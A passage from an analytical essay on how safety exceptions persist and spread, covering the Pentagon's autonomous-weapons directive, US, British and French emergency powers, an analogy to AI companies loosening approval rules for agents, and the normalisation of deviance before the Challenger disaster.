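Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign and wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, compared the two versions shortly after the update. It agreed that the policy had not changed radically, welcomed the geographic limits, and accepted that exempting defence against equipment might be legitimate. Its main complaint was that the Pentagon had kept the waiver and still hadn't defined an "appropriate" level of human judgment. The US government said in a 2018 paper that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. That is probably true, but it gives outsiders no way to tell when the level is too low.

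They also objected to several changes of wording, and an unnamed Pentagon official answered some of them at a briefing:

| Change in 2023 | Human Rights Watch's concern | The official's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall" became "will" | "Shall" indicates a legal obligation | The department's style guide requires it |
| An "unintended engagement" became force used *against* unintended targets, where it had been force that *damaged* them | Testing might ignore harm to civilians from an attack on the intended target | The aim was to broaden the term |
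| A reference to "loss of control" disappeared | "Control" covers both the judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm | The word had caused confusion with "judgment" |

The first answer is convincing, since the style guide does tell drafters to avoid "shall". Human Rights Watch has the better case on the second concern because, whatever the drafters intended, a weapon that hits the right target and wrecks the building next door fits the old definition more easily than the new one. The third concern is weaker than it looks, because the deleted phrase was about unauthorised people taking over a weapon and had little to do with how closely its own operators controlled it.

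Human Rights Watch also noticed that the 2012 directive required testing to "ensure" that weapons were robust, while the 2023 version required "sufficient confidence" that they were. The new phrase is more accurate, because no test can guarantee that a weapon will never fail, but it also leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year afterwards. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and for making systems reliable and controllable, aims that are in tension.

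The deadline was 3 September. As of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, but it could have issued one without publishing it, since the law only requires it to tell the defence committees. It is therefore unclear whether the 2023 exemptions are still in force, and what any new text exempts.

Yearly review is a large change, because Pentagon rules require the department to update or cancel a directive only within ten years, and it took slightly more than ten to replace the 2012 text. AI changes quickly, and annual revision would let officials correct mistakes sooner, but it would also give people who want an exemption ten chances a decade to ask for one. At the illustrative rates used earlier for a ratchet, one review leaves 10% of a rule exempt and ten leave 60%. Officials who met every year would probably change less each time, but there is no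 reason to expect the smaller changes to offset the greater number of reviews exactly.

The same memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency can waive this requirement for at most one year, and only if its head reports the waiver to the White House in writing within 30 days. The 2012 waiver for autonomous weapons had no such limit.

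Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June asking what considerations were going into the rewrite. He had received no reply when he spoke to the news outlet NOTUS. He worried that the Pentagon would move too fast, and that removing people from decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator had "always been in the loop" when the military used autonomous capabilities.

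The official's reassurance doesn't match the policy. Before the 2023 update, CSIS had pointed out that the directive neither used the phrase "human in the loop" nor required one. The 2023 version likewise lets supervised weapons attack without a person approving each target, and it permits unsupervised weapons that pass senior review. The military may choose to keep a person involved in every important decision, but a later secretary could choose differently without changing the directive.

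Horowitz, by then out of government, was less worried about the rewrite than Gallego was. He trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but thought Congress could usefully put the central role of human judgment into law. People still disagree on the definitions, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating them. The definitions affect the exemptions directly, because a weapon that doesn't count as autonomous doesn't need an exemption.

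Other signs suggest that the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. In January Hegseth had issued a strategy that treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI. The strategy's requirement that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models led to the dispute with Anthropic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

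### A bill that protects the review and widens the exemption

In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, proposed to put the review into law. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* is stricter than the directive in several ways. Approvals would expire after three years. The military could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill's list of exceptions omits non-lethal electronic weapons, which the 2012 directive exempted, so they would need review.

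The bill is nevertheless looser on supervised defence. Its first exception covers supervised weapons that attack equipment to stop time-critical or saturation attacks. The defence need not be local, and whatever the weapon is defending need not have people in it. The second exception covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles, even against attacks that aren't especially fast or large.

| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | Coons–Reed bill |
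|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervision** | Required | Required | Required, but with a separate exception for some unsupervised weapons |
| **Targets** | Anything except people | Equipment | Equipment |
| **What the weapon may defend** | Installations with people in them; the crewed platform carrying the weapon | The same, plus networked defence of crewed platforms and defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles | Anything, against fast or massed attacks; deployed uncrewed vehicles, against any attack |
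| **What an exempt weapon escapes** | Senior review | Senior review | The review, and the bill's general requirements as well |

The last row matters most. Under the directive, an exempt weapon does not need review by senior officials but still has to allow for human judgment. Under the bill, it would also be exempt from the duties to monitor deployed weapons and to give operators a way to switch off a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. The directive might still impose similar duties, but the Pentagon can rewrite it at any time, the problem the bill was meant to solve.

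The exception for unsupervised weapons goes further than either directive, although it has better safeguards than the older exemptions. The secretary must review the weapon and find it safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision. He must then notify the congressional defence committees, any one of which can block the exception by objecting within 30 days. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than a tired operator with a minute to decide, as in the Patriot case, requiring the operator would lead to more deaths. But the secretary would be judging his own department's evidence and using it to exempt the weapon from later requirements.

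The bill would also let an under secretary temporarily waive the updated legal review that precedes fielding, in a real conflict or for a "compelling national interest". In 2012, the deputy secretary could waive every part of the senior review except the legal review.

Coons and Reed very probably did not mean to weaken oversight, since almost everything else in the bill adds to it. They seem to have started from the exemptions as they stood in 2023 and simplified them, much as Congress started from the telephone ruling in Volokh's surveillance example.

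Congress was also considering other language in its annual defence bill. As of July, according to Basumallik and colleagues, the House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. The Senate version was more detailed but did not directly address the waiver, so it was unclear whether the waiver would survive.

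### Recording every refusal

In autumn 2026 the Pentagon put pressure on the remaining checks but, as far as is publicly known, did not amend the directive. Unauthorised drones had been flying over US bases more often, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. According to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth ordered officials on 28 September to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. He also wanted to shorten safety reviews and cut approvals for tested software from months to weeks or days.

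A corrected version dated 5 November required officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, also reports that completed legal reviews would now reach the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

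There is a good argument for recording delays. An official who blocks a useful weapon rarely gets the blame when a drone gets through, so reviewers may be too cautious, and a written record would correct that. But Vincent's reports don't describe a matching record of approvals that turn out badly. If refusing creates paperwork and approving doesn't, reviewers will approve more, including in doubtful cases, and exceptions will become more likely even though the rule hasn't changed.

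Many counter-drone weapons need no exemption, because a person aims and fires them. A supervised autonomous gun guarding a base with people in it would have qualified for the exemption even in 2012, if the attack was fast or large enough. A single small drone is less likely to meet that condition than a missile. A drone detected three kilometres away and flying at 30 metres a second takes 100 seconds to arrive. That is long enough for someone to look at a screen and decide whether to fire, but not long enough to do so for each drone in a swarm of fifty. An exemption based on a lack of time should therefore apply to the swarm and not to the single drone, but the same weapon would probably guard against both, and its builders would want a single approval.

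Oversight staff are scarce as well. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). That office doesn't conduct the senior review, but the department would probably struggle to review its policy thoroughly every year with so few people working on AI oversight.

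### Spread or adaptation?

The exemption has stayed within its first limits in some respects and spread beyond them in others, and the evidence for spread is stronger. Since 2012 it has grown to cover similar cases where most, but not all, of the original reason applies. Networked defence still protects a crew, but from another platform. Defending an uncrewed boat still means stopping an attack, but nobody aboard is in danger. The Coons–Reed bill would drop the requirement that the defence be local. Neither the 2023 text nor the bill removes any of the original defensive cases, and the bill appears to build on the 2023 list. The accumulation view predicts this pattern.

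The case for adaptation is that the military's equipment changed. In 2012 few planners needed a rule for defending uncrewed ships, and by 2023 the Navy was preparing to rely on them. Officials published the new text and added a geographic limit and a rule on upgrades. Those additions are hard to explain if the drafters were only looking for ways around the review. In the last version the Pentagon is known to have published, two of the original conditions remain. Supervised weapons exempt from senior review may not select people as targets, and a person must be able to stop the weapons.

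Pressure is the weakest explanation for the 2023 changes, since Horowitz's team was revising a directive already due for replacement and faced no public emergency. It best explains the 2026 changes, when Hegseth was responding to drones over American bases and to a president who had asked for fewer barriers.

The practical loss is much harder to measure than the change in the text. If no weapon had needed senior review by 2019, extending the exemption may have removed a check that officials would never have carried out. It may equally have exempted the first weapons that would have needed review, because uncrewed vessels with their own defences are the kind of novel system the review was meant for. The reports that Congress now receives could settle this if they list which weapons went through the review and which programmes relied on an exemption to avoid it.

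## Whether temporary exceptions end: emergency powers

The exemption for defensive weapons never had an end date. Governments that take emergency powers usually promise to give them back, so these powers are a better test of whether exceptions are harder to withdraw than to grant. The accumulation view predicts that many of these powers will outlast the emergencies that justified them, while the learning view predicts that governments will drop most of them once the need has passed.

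### Why emergency powers might stay

The best-known account of the ratchet is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. In each crisis it raised taxes, started new programmes and regulated more of the economy. According to the economics website Econlib's summary, the government gave up much of the added power after each crisis but always kept some. For example, Congress began requiring employers to withhold income tax from wages in 1943 to pay for the war, and they still do. The book's publisher, the Independent Institute, says that by conventional measures the government of the 1980s was three to six times its size in 1900.

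Higgs did not think a crisis was enough by itself to expand government. According to the F. A. Hayek Program, a research centre that works in a similar tradition, ideology plays a large part in his theory and can either check a government in an emergency or help it expand. The Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* adds that the ratchet depends on opportunists inside and outside government who use the crisis to get things they already wanted.

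The law professor Oren Gross wrote *Chaos and Rules* (2003) soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that people tolerate harsh emergency measures because they assume the measures will stay separate from ordinary law. They expect them to apply only for a while, only in some other place, or only to some other group. He also collected cases where this separation failed.

One such exception began in Northern Ireland in 1988, when the British government limited a suspect's right to stay silent. Ministers said that terrorists were exploiting the right, but the government put the limit into ordinary criminal law, so it covered suspected shoplifters too. In 1994 Parliament copied the provisions almost word for word into the law of England and Wales. Opposition was much louder than in 1988, but many of the opponents had let the first version pass, and six years of debate had accustomed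 the public to the idea that the right could be limited.

Officials also get used to the convenience of emergency powers. Israeli governments rarely used their power to issue emergency regulations until the war of 1973. From 1974 they used it almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters, because ordering people back to work was easier than negotiating with them. Gross also describes the regulations that Britain imposed on Palestine in 1945 and that Israel inherited. Jewish lawyers in Palestine had condemned them as a grave danger to life and freedom, and in 1951 Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called them Nazi and tyrannical. Decades later, when Begin's own government reformed the rules on detention, it wrote in its official commentary that a state under siege could not give up special measures.

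These cases show how an emergency power can spread, but Gross chose them because it did. They can't tell us how often that happens.

### Why they might recede

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule rejected the ratchet theory in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argued that people always trade liberty against security, and that the executive is best placed to make the trade in an emergency, so Congress and the courts should defer to it more than usual. They also argued that governments make mistakes in a crisis, but not consistently in one direction, and that the constitutional structure recovers when the danger fades. In *Online Symposium* (2007), they named elections, political competition and limited public scrutiny as the checks on abuse, and wanted judges to stay mostly out of the way.

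Their best objection is that the ratchet has no clear mechanism. Something must let powers grow but stop them from shrinking, and it isn't obvious why voters who can grant a power cannot take it back. *Accommodating emergencies*, an earlier article by Posner and Vermeule, attributes the growth of executive power to long-term changes in technology and population. It also notes an opposite trend, the rise of individual rights.

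Growth in government power unrelated to crises is a serious problem for Higgs's evidence. Suppose that a government's power grows by 2% a year for reasons unrelated to any crisis, and that a war temporarily pushes it higher. Seven years after the war began, the government will be about 15% more powerful than before, even if it has given up all the power it took for the war. A proper test would compare its power with what it would have been without the war, which nobody can observe.

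Yet Posner and Vermeule wrote that the 2001 attacks had permanently strengthened the executive, at least until conditions changed dramatically again, because terrorists could now reach the United States more easily and kill more people. They predicted that even a President Clinton or Obama with a Democratic Congress would not cut back any of the Bush administration's methods. They were about half right. Barack Obama banned coercive interrogation on his second full day in office, but he later signed extensions of the Patriot Act, the main surveillance law passed after the attacks.

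Both sides expected the powers to last but disagreed about whether they should. If the danger is permanent, a permanent power may be a sensible response. Vermeule (2008) makes a related point about the initial grant of power, which is that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, but the question is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. The most informative cases are therefore those where the original danger shrank but the power stayed.

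In *Terror Conflated?*, a review of Posner and Vermeule's book, Ni Aolain, who has written a book on emergency powers with Gross, answers that research in many countries has found these powers are rarely short-lived. She accepts that courts should give a government some latitude just after an attack, but thinks they should examine its actions more closely as time passes. Posner and Vermeule leave out this later scrutiny, although it would preserve most of what they want from a fast executive.

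### A law meant to end emergencies

In 1973 a US Senate committee reported that the country was still formally in four states of emergency, the oldest dating from the bank failures of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which cancelled the powers that presidents held under the old emergencies and set rules for new ones.

Under the Act, a president must publish the declaration, send it to Congress and name the laws he intends to use. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026) explains that the emergency then ends automatically after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Both houses of Congress are supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it, but for decades they ignored this duty. The Act doesn't define an emergency. *Forty-Eight Emergencies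 and Counting* (The Preamble) points out that the Act also doesn't explain what powers a declaration gives the president. Those powers depend on a long list of other laws, including one on dumping garbage at sea.

At first, majorities in both houses of Congress could end an emergency without the president's consent. The Supreme Court removed this check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, by ruling that Congress cannot overrule the executive with a measure that never goes to the president for signature or veto. Congress rewrote the Act to comply in 1985. Since then, presidents have been able to veto a resolution ending an emergency, and Congress has needed two thirds of each house to override the veto. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override either veto.

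The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists every declaration and its status as of late June 2026. Of the 89 emergencies that presidents declared between November 1979 and July 2025, at least 45 were still in force, a dozen of them at least twenty years old. Another 34 had ended. Presidents ended 32, one expired, and Congress ended one, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. Four more seem to have expired because nobody renewed them, and the list records neither a renewal nor an end for six recent ones.

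Half the emergencies on the list are therefore still in force, but the later ones have been much less likely to end. Of the 29 declared by the end of 2000, 17 ended within ten years, including one that nobody renewed. Only five of the 27 declared from 2001 to 2015 did. That works out to a yearly chance of ending of about 8% for the first group and 2% for the second, close to the two restoration rates used earlier to illustrate a ratchet. Four of the endings in the first group were nominal, because the president revoked the emergency and covered the same subject with a new one. Without those four, 13 of 25 ended within ten years, still a much higher share than five of 27.

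Part of the reason is that presidents now declare emergencies over problems that won't end. The early declarations were often about a particular government, such as Panama's or Nicaragua's, and ended when that government changed. Later ones deal with malicious hacking, human rights abuse and international crime. Declaring an emergency over hacking in effect creates a permanent power, which the president renews by signing a notice every year.

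The oldest emergency still in force began on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Trump renewed it for a forty-eighth year in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), a notice of about a page dated 3 November. The notice gives two reasons: relations with Iran are not yet normal, and the two countries are still carrying out the January 1981 agreements that freed the hostages, so the settlement of the crisis has become a reason to continue the emergency.

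Expiry dates seem to have little force in such a system. According to the list, a second emergency concerning Iran, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because its renewal came late. The president then continued it as if there had been no gap.

This is good evidence that an exception will last if the person using it can renew it by signing a page. It is weaker evidence that people lose liberty as a result, since most of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreigners, and many would survive an honest review. The emergency over Belarus, for example, has made very few Americans less free. The main harm is that the word "emergency" no longer means much, which makes a doubtful declaration easier to issue. From 1981 to early 2025, presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term. Trump had declared more than that within months of returning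 to office, according to a New York Times analysis reposted in beSpacific's *How Trump Used 10 Emergency Declarations to Justify Hundreds of Actions*.

Elections have had some effect, as Posner and Vermeule would expect. Joe Biden ended the border emergency on his first day as president, and Trump restored it on the first day of his second term. An emergency over the International Criminal Court also ended under Biden and returned under Trump. Voters can evidently remove an exception, but they don't reliably restore the earlier law.

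### Britain's temporary act

On 21 November 1974 bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, aimed at the Irish Republican Army (IRA). Police could hold a suspect for 48 hours without charge, and the home secretary could add five days. He could also exclude people from Great Britain without trial. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who introduced these powers, called them draconian.

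The Act would lapse unless Parliament renewed it every six months, and later every year. Parliament always renewed it, and replaced it with new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The 1984 version extended the detention powers to international terrorism. By 2000, two years after the peace agreement in Northern Ireland, the danger that had justified the temporary law had greatly diminished, but Parliament passed a permanent Terrorism Act that year covering violence for any political, religious or ideological cause.

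This can reasonably be defended. Lord Lloyd, a judge, reviewed the law in 1996 and recommended permanent legislation even if peace came to Northern Ireland, because of the threat from abroad. The attacks of 2001 and the London bombings of 2005 made that advice look wise. The government also gave up some of the old powers, including the exclusion power, which it let lapse in 1998 and left out of the new Act.

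The limit on detention without charge gives a more exact picture:

| Change made in | Longest detention of a terrorism suspect without charge | Who had to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 7 days | The home secretary |
| 2000 | 7 days | A judge |
| 2003 | 14 days | A judge |
| 2006 | 28 days | A judge |
| 2011 | 14 days | A judge |

The limit doubled twice and then halved, much as Higgs would predict. The 28-day limit needed yearly renewal, and a new government that had promised to restore civil liberties let it expire in January 2011. The table also shows that judicial oversight improved. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain for holding suspects for more than four days without bringing them before a judge. Parliament took twelve years to respond, but the permanent Act put judges in charge of extensions. Whether suspects were better off in 2011 than in 1974 depends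 on how much weight one gives to a judge's approval against a possible extra week in detention.

### France's emergency, and its afterlife

France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, while gunmen and bombers were killing 130 people in and around Paris. The government used a 1955 law, written for the war in Algeria, that let officials order searches and confine people to their homes without asking a judge first. The cabinet could declare an emergency for only twelve days, and any extension needed a vote in Parliament.

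The French parliament extended the state of emergency six times. On Bastille Day 2016, President François Hollande announced that it would stop at the end of July. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and Hollande reversed his decision within hours. No politician wants to have ended an emergency the day before an attack, and few people would have blamed Hollande for keeping this one going for another month.

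Police carried out more than 4,000 searches under these powers. In the first weeks, officials also used them to confine two dozen climate activists to their homes during the Paris climate conference. France's highest administrative court upheld the confinements because, it said, the police were too busy with terrorism to handle violent protests as well.

France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, but only after Parliament had put narrower versions of four emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could still search homes, restrict where suspects went, close places of worship and set up security zones. They now had to connect these measures to terrorism, and searches needed a judge's permission. Parliament set the powers to expire at the end of 2020, extended them for seven months, and made them permanent in July 2021.

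Although France ended its state of emergency, police could still do things in 2021 that they couldn't do in early November 2015. Gross's article describes how a power begins as an emergency measure, officials come to depend on it, and the legislature eventually writes the practice into ordinary law. But the French powers shrank during this process, which his article addresses less fully.

### A power that did lapse

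When Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, it gave sixteen surveillance provisions an expiry date at the end of 2005. Gross doubted in 2003 that these dates would make much difference. He was mostly right, since in 2006 Congress made fourteen of the sixteen permanent and extended the other two.

One of the two was Section 215, which let the FBI get business records and other "tangible things" with an order from a secret court. From 2006 the government used it to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Hardly anyone outside government suspected this until Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013. Congress banned the bulk collection in 2015 and let a narrower phone programme continue. It kept extending Section 215 itself until the power expired on 15 March 2020, and did not revive it in the years that followed.

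Three things came together to end it:

- Both houses and the president had to agree on a new law. The Senate added extra protections for people under surveillance, Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders withdrew the bill because they no longer had the votes.
- Its opponents had become unusually strong. Many Democrats had long disliked the law, and many Republicans had turned against FBI surveillance after an inspector general found serious errors in the bureau's applications to monitor a former Trump adviser.
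- The government didn't need it very badly. The National Security Agency had already shut down the narrower phone programme, which had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice produced information that the FBI did not already have. Investigators could also keep using the lapsed power in cases that had begun before it expired.

The first reason is the most general. The president can extend a national emergency just by signing a notice, so it continues even when others disagree, whereas Section 215 lapsed because three separate parties had to agree to renew it and did not. But it had survived under the same arrangement for more than eighteen years, while most members of Congress thought it useful or feared being blamed for another attack. An expiry date gives opponents a chance to end a power but does not guarantee that they will succeed.

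### Evidence from many countries

A handful of well-known cases from three democracies is a poor sample, but larger studies deal more with what governments do during an emergency than with how long the powers last. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared how countries coped with natural disasters. About nine in ten constitutions provide for emergencies, and some give the executive many more advantages than others do. For a disaster of a given severity, more people died in countries where the executive had more of these advantages, although stronger powers would be expected to save lives. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

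*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) followed sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. That figure probably overstates the damage emergencies do, since leaders who already want to weaken democracy have more reason to declare them.

The pandemic is the clearest evidence against a simple ratchet. In 2020 governments almost everywhere closed schools and businesses and told people to stay at home, often with little debate. Within about three years nearly all of them had dropped these rules, contrary to some commentators' predictions that lockdowns would become a permanent tool of government. There were exceptions, such as Hungary, whose government gained power to rule by decree because of the virus and in 2022 secured a new state of emergency because of the war in Ukraine.

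Lockdowns were different because they burdened nearly everybody, including voters, shopkeepers and ministers' own families, who wanted them to end. Powers to detain terrorism suspects or freeze foreigners' bank accounts fall on people with few votes, while the officials who use these powers would notice immediately if they lost them. This suggests that an emergency power recedes when the people it burdens can end it, which is a better prediction than either side's general theory offers.

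### How far a company resembles a government

By that test, exceptions to a safety commitment look likely to last. When a company lets its AI agents work without approval, it spares its staff a chore, and the added risk falls mostly on outsiders who may not know about it. Unlike a shopkeeper under lockdown, nobody inside the company has a strong personal reason to want the exception to end.

Companies also renew exceptions much as presidents renew emergencies. The team that uses an exception usually judges whether it is still needed, and the exception continues unless somebody acts to end it. The National Emergencies Act is stricter than ordinary company practice in one respect, because the president must publish a reason every year. An engineer who gave an agent broad permissions during an outage may never have to mention them again.

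The comparison is weaker for outside checks. A company has no voters, and courts can seldom make it restore an internal safeguard, though laws such as California's may hold it to its published framework. Customers rarely see these safeguards. Staff do, and they can complain, leak or resign, which makes them the closest thing to an opposition. Rivals are less likely to fill that role, because a competing developer usually gains more by copying an exception than by opposing it, whereas a politician can win votes by promising to abolish an unpopular power.

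A company's emergency may also never end. Posner and Vermeule defended lasting powers by arguing that the terrorist threat had become permanent, and a company can make the same argument about competition. If "a rival may overtake us" justifies suspending a safeguard, the justification will hold as long as the company has rivals.

Companies, however, can reverse their decisions much faster. Ending a US emergency against the president's wishes takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress, but a chief executive can restore an approval rule in an afternoon. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training needed no legislation. A company that leaves an exception in place for years therefore has less excuse than Congress does.

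Gross proposed a different remedy, the extra-legal measures model. Under it, officials who believe that a crisis requires them to break the law should do so openly, then ask the public to approve or punish what they did. The law stays the same, so there is no exception to renew. Gross argued that uncertainty about the public's verdict would make officials hesitate. A company could treat its safety rules the same way. An engineer who bypassed a check to stop an attack would report it the next morning and wait for a decision. Finding someone to make that decision would be difficult, because the executives who would normally make it may be the people who were in a hurry.

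## Whether organisations notice that their own standards have moved

Gross's remedy depends on people knowing when they have broken a rule. At NASA in the early 1980s, engineers and managers accepted more and more damage to a critical seal on the space shuttle, and most of them thought they were following the rules. On 28 January 1986 the seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board.

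Challenger is probably the best-documented case of the gradual slide that the accumulation view predicts, though people still dispute how much the managers knew.

### Two rubber rings

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. At ignition, gas pressure would push heat-resistant putty inwards, compress the air behind it and force the first ring into the gap. If that ring failed, the second would seal the joint. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

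In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, recommended a redesign. He then wrote two memos, signed by a more senior colleague, that warned of "catastrophic failure" and called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". NASA fitted larger rings and thicker shims but kept the joint.

### From surprise to accepted risk

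On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 1.3 mm into one of the rings. No recovered booster ever showed worse damage to a first ring in that type of joint, yet the booster's managers did not mention it at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as having no backup. Shuttle rules required a backup, so NASA waived the requirement the following spring, a week before a launch. Several managers still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

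O-ring damage became common in 1984, although the designers had allowed for no erosion. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 2.3 mm from a ring, and found in a laboratory test that a ring missing 2.4 mm could still hold the pressure. That left a margin of about 5%, and NASA approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to this way of thinking about margins. He wrote that if a new bridge carries its expected load but a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the beam was never supposed to crack.

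A safety check caused part of the damage. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the rings to look for leaks, and the air could blow holes in the putty. Those holes could later focus hot gas on the first ring. NASA raised the test pressure so that the putty could not hide a leak. In the joints around the nozzle, ring problems then rose from 12% of flights to 56%, and to 88% after the pressure was raised again. Engineers knew about the connection and had a defensible reason for accepting more ring damage in exchange for a more reliable leak test, but the decision also made it ordinary to find a damaged ring after a flight.

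The flight of January 1985 was the coldest so far, with the joints at 12°C (53°F). Soot got past the first ring in two of the main joints, and heat reached a second ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". Marshall's project office heard an 18-page briefing that mentioned temperature, while headquarters got a single chart that left it out. The chart gave "redundancy" as one reason the risk was acceptable, although NASA had officially stopped counting on the second ring two years earlier.

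### Six waivers in a row

On a flight in April 1985, the first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. Gas removed 4.3 mm of it, nearly double the calculated maximum, and also burned into the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's written definition, the constraint should have held up launches until somebody solved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude it would not recur on the next flight.

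Mulloy treated the constraint as a duty to discuss the problem before each flight, and waived it six times in a row. His argument was that engineers believed the old, gentler leak test had missed a bad ring and the stronger test would catch the next one. But the same person could impose and waive the constraint, and the officials above Marshall who approved launches did not know it existed.

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring erosion problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the proposal, but staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, so Challenger flew with no waiver on record.

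By the time of the Challenger accident, the staff who tracked problems were comparing each flight with earlier flights instead of with the design. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, reviewed the records and found that nobody had logged O-ring erosion as an anomaly because the booster project had not been classifying it as one. The Rogers Commission concluded that tracking only problems outside previous experience had let major ones drop out of the system. Once people accepted the damage as normal, they stopped keeping the record that might have made them reconsider.

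### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold rubber would be too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. In their bench tests, a ring at 38°C stayed in contact with the metal. At 24°C it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 10°C it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. In flight, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second.

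During a conference call that evening, Thiokol recommended not launching below 12°C, the lowest temperature it had experience with. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a flight. He later recalled saying something to the effect that NASA might then be unable to launch until April.

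Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching.

Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready to fly. That night it had tried to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. He did not realise for several days that the burden of proof had switched, so a standard can evidently move in a single evening without the people applying it noticing.

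NASA's safety staff were not on the call because nobody had thought to invite them. The officials who made the final decision never learned that Thiokol had objected.

### Gamble or mistake?

According to *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025), the sociologist Diane Vaughan at first took the Challenger disaster for ordinary misconduct by calculating managers. She changed her mind after years in the archives. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the disaster was a mistake. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she explained why she rejected the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Her main evidence is that the actions described as violations by the commission that investigated the disaster conformed to NASA's rules.

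Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers expected a new, reusable spacecraft to come back with some damage. Each time they found a damaged ring, they looked for a local cause, fixed it and used tests to show the risk was acceptable. Flights without damage followed, which seemed to confirm the analysis. The next incident was only slightly worse than damage they had already accepted.

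Schedule pressure also mattered, but Vaughan thinks it worked mostly by shaping what seemed reasonable. Stopping flights for months of tests looked extravagant when the numbers indicated that the joint was safe. Engineers trusted figures over intuition, so they gave little weight to Boisjoly's feeling that the soot from the cold flight looked worse. Following every procedure reassured people that they had reached the right answer.

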